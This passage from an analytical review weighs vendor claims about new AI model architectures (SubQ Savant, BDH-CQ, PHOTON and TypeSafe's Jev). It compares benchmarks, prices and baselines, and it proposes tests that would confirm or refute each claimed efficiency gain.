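There is little evidence on quality at extreme lengths. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) describes Appen's second commissioned test, in which the model had to find a single planted fact. At 12 million tokens, it succeeded on 49 of 50 samples (98%), which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. A smaller "nano" model produced this score, although the technical report attributes it to SubQ-1.1-Small. Finding one fact is also the easiest kind of retrieval. In Appen's May test, accuracy at only 128,000 tokens fell from 100% with one planted fact to 68% on the hardest task, which had eight keys.

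Later results look better, though the company measured them itself. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a successor on 2 December that scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens. It starts answering a prompt of 1 million tokens in 10.3 seconds and one of 4 million in 45 seconds, so the whole model's response time grows almost in proportion to the length of the prompt. Savant stops at 4 million tokens, although the company had advertised 12 million in May. The chief executive, Alex Whedon, says he wants customers to get used to such long inputs first, and 20 design partners are helping the company refine the model (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*).

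The price list shows how much the baseline matters. Subquadratic advertises Savant as 20 times cheaper than Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which is accurate at $0.10 against $2.00 per million input tokens. On the company's own benchmarks, however, Sonnet scores higher on three of the four tests that both models took. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is a closer match:

| | Savant | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
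| Reasoning over several documents (AA-LCR) | 84.5 | 84.2 | 82.2 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 66.4 | 66.6 | 71.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.4 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| Financial tasks (Fin-RATE) | 52.2 | 46.4 | 64.8 |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.10 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.50 | $0.75 | $10.00 |

Savant is 1.5 to 2 times cheaper than Luna. Customers who need 4 million tokens can't use Luna, which is limited to a million. But Whedon told Dotson that the businesses he works with typically limit themselves to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. At those lengths, even eliminating attention's compute entirely would save far less than it would at 12 million. One customer, the data company CRED, says Savant matched frontier models on financial filings at about a twentieth of the cost. CRED's statement deserves some weight because it is a paying user,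 even if it hasn't published the test.

An unpaid tester could confirm the narrow claim by measuring the whole attention layer, including the selection step, at 12 million tokens and running retrieval tasks with many facts at the same length. Subquadratic has promised public results for individual prompts through the evaluation company LayerLens, which would help in judging quality. The claim would be refuted if the work done in the selection step grew with the square of the text's length, or if accuracy collapsed between 4 and 12 million tokens. To learn what the architecture contributes, somebody would have to give the donor model the same long-text training while keeping its original attention.

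#### BDH-CQ

Pathway's model solves visual puzzles without writing out its reasoning. *BDH-CQ* (2026) says that the examples in a puzzle update a recurrent memory, and the model then works on the answer through repeated internal calculations. Pathway (2026) reports a score of 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, about one-eleventh of the cost for GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting.

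Pathway also gives a larger figure, 57x, based on Luna's price before OpenAI cut it by 80% on 30 July. The price cut removed four-fifths of the advantage without any change to either model. The comparison is also between Pathway's calculated running cost and a price that presumably includes OpenAI's profit. If half of Luna's new price were profit, the gap in running costs would be under 6x. Luna also solved more of the puzzles, 34.2%.

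To its credit, Pathway had an outside group test the deployed system, published the group's report, and invites others to repeat the test. Pathway says the group reproduced the score. Testing through the model's interface can confirm the answers, but not that the architecture explains the low cost. Whatever its architecture, a specialist model with 150 million parameters should be cheaper than a general model that also writes essays and code.

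A small transformer built for the same puzzles would be a fairer baseline. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde describes training one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public puzzles. Over 400 puzzles, 67 cents is about $0.0017 each. That is 2.4 times Pathway's figure, but it includes training, and the score is almost 15 points higher. An earlier version, which mvakde calls "just a vanilla transformer" in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had reached 27.5% for $2.

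The match is also imperfect. This transformer trains on the examples from the puzzles it will solve, so it would need more training for a new puzzle. BDH-CQ learns each puzzle from the examples in its prompt, which is harder and more useful, but its $0.0007 figure excludes the cost of training.

In the shrinkage calculation, a reported gain of 11x with an error of 0.5 has a 0.5% chance of being a true tenfold gain if 0.2% of claims are breakthroughs, and a 4% chance if 2% are. The table uses 2%. Two results would confirm the claim. The first is a test on hidden puzzles with measured running costs. The second is a comparison in which a transformer of the same size as BDH-CQ, trained on the same data and also not retrained for each puzzle, needs ten times the compute to reach the same score. If the transformer needed no more than two or three times the compute, the claim about the architecture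 would fail, although BDH-CQ would still be a cheap puzzle solver.

#### PHOTON

Fujitsu claims that PHOTON has 475 times the throughput at 1.2 billion parameters. With an error of 0.5 and a breakthrough rate of 0.2%, the formula would give this claim an 88% chance of being a real tenfold gain, compared with 3% for the claim of 30x. Taking that result at face value would reward companies for exaggerating.

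Using the same error for both claims is a mistake. Extreme factors usually come from unusual conditions, so the likely error should grow with the claim. With an error of 1.0, the chance falls to about 2%, or to 13% if 2% of claims are breakthroughs. The table uses 5%.

A new design might raise throughput by more than it reduces arithmetic. When a transformer generates text, the chip has to reread the stored keys and values for every token, and this memory traffic often takes longer than the calculations. A design that stores less can generate text faster and serve more users at once on the same chip. The two benefits multiply. For example, a 19-fold speedup and a 25-fold memory saving give a 475-fold gain in throughput per gigabyte of memory. An operator with memory to spare would get only the 19-fold speedup.

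To confirm a tenfold gain, a tester would compare PHOTON with a modern transformer that has the same loss and whose attention heads share keys and values. Both would run on the same chips, with the same text lengths and limit on how long each user waits. A second comparison at 10 billion parameters or more would show whether the gain persists at that size. The claim would be refuted in practice if the advantage fell below 10x at ordinary text lengths, or if PHOTON had to be much larger than the transformer to reach the same loss.

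#### Jev

TypeSafe AI's Jev takes a situation and some questions from a program and returns a choice from a list, a score or a yes-or-no probability instead of written text. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, claims that on such tasks it is about as intelligent as existing language models and two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* reports the company's largest figures as 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra.

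Much of that speed could come from not writing text before the answer. A language model that writes 100 tokens before its answer needs 100 sequential passes through the network. A model that returns only the answer can do it in one pass, whatever its architecture, and Jev also handles several questions in parallel. Almeida credits a new architecture, a new training method and a parallel way of producing answers, but the headline factors don't separate their effects.

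*What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that TypeSafe expects large language models to keep the complex work while Jev makes the many small decisions in between. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* notes that TypeSafe also published Jev's weaknesses, which include unreliable counting, trouble with questions that need several steps, and lower accuracy when the input contains irrelevant material. These limits may not matter much for sorting support requests or checking whether a command is safe.

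Outside users have confirmed part of the speedup. An engineer at the software company Vercel said that replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with Jev in one safety check made answers more accurate and 5 to 18 times faster, but Vercel published neither the accuracy measure nor the test set. Another engineer ran about 22,500 queries on ten public datasets for an estimated $2.19. Neither case included a comparison with an ordinary classifier or a language model restricted to the same fixed answers, which is the baseline that matters most for the architecture.

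Subquadratic released a decision model, SubQ Snap, on 12 October, four weeks after Jev. By mid-November, about two months after Jev's launch, Subquadratic was charging $0.04 per million tokens for it, almost the same as Jev's launch price of $0.042. The company's home page also reproduced a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which seven decision models scored higher than the current version of Jev. The ranking compares quality, not price, and it may flatter Subquadratic, which chose to show it. The similar price is indirect evidence that fits the view that most of the saving comes from not writing text, which anyone can copy. But Subquadratic's low price could also come from its sparse attention or from accepting a thin profit margin.

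A public test of the narrow claim would compare speed at equal accuracy on decisions TypeSafe didn't choose. The claim would be confirmed if Jev were at least ten times as fast as the best language model that writes its answers, and would fail if language models on their shortest settings came within a factor of ten of Jev's speed. The decisive test of the architecture would be to retrain an open transformer of similar size to return the same choices and probabilities in a single pass, then time both models on the same chip.
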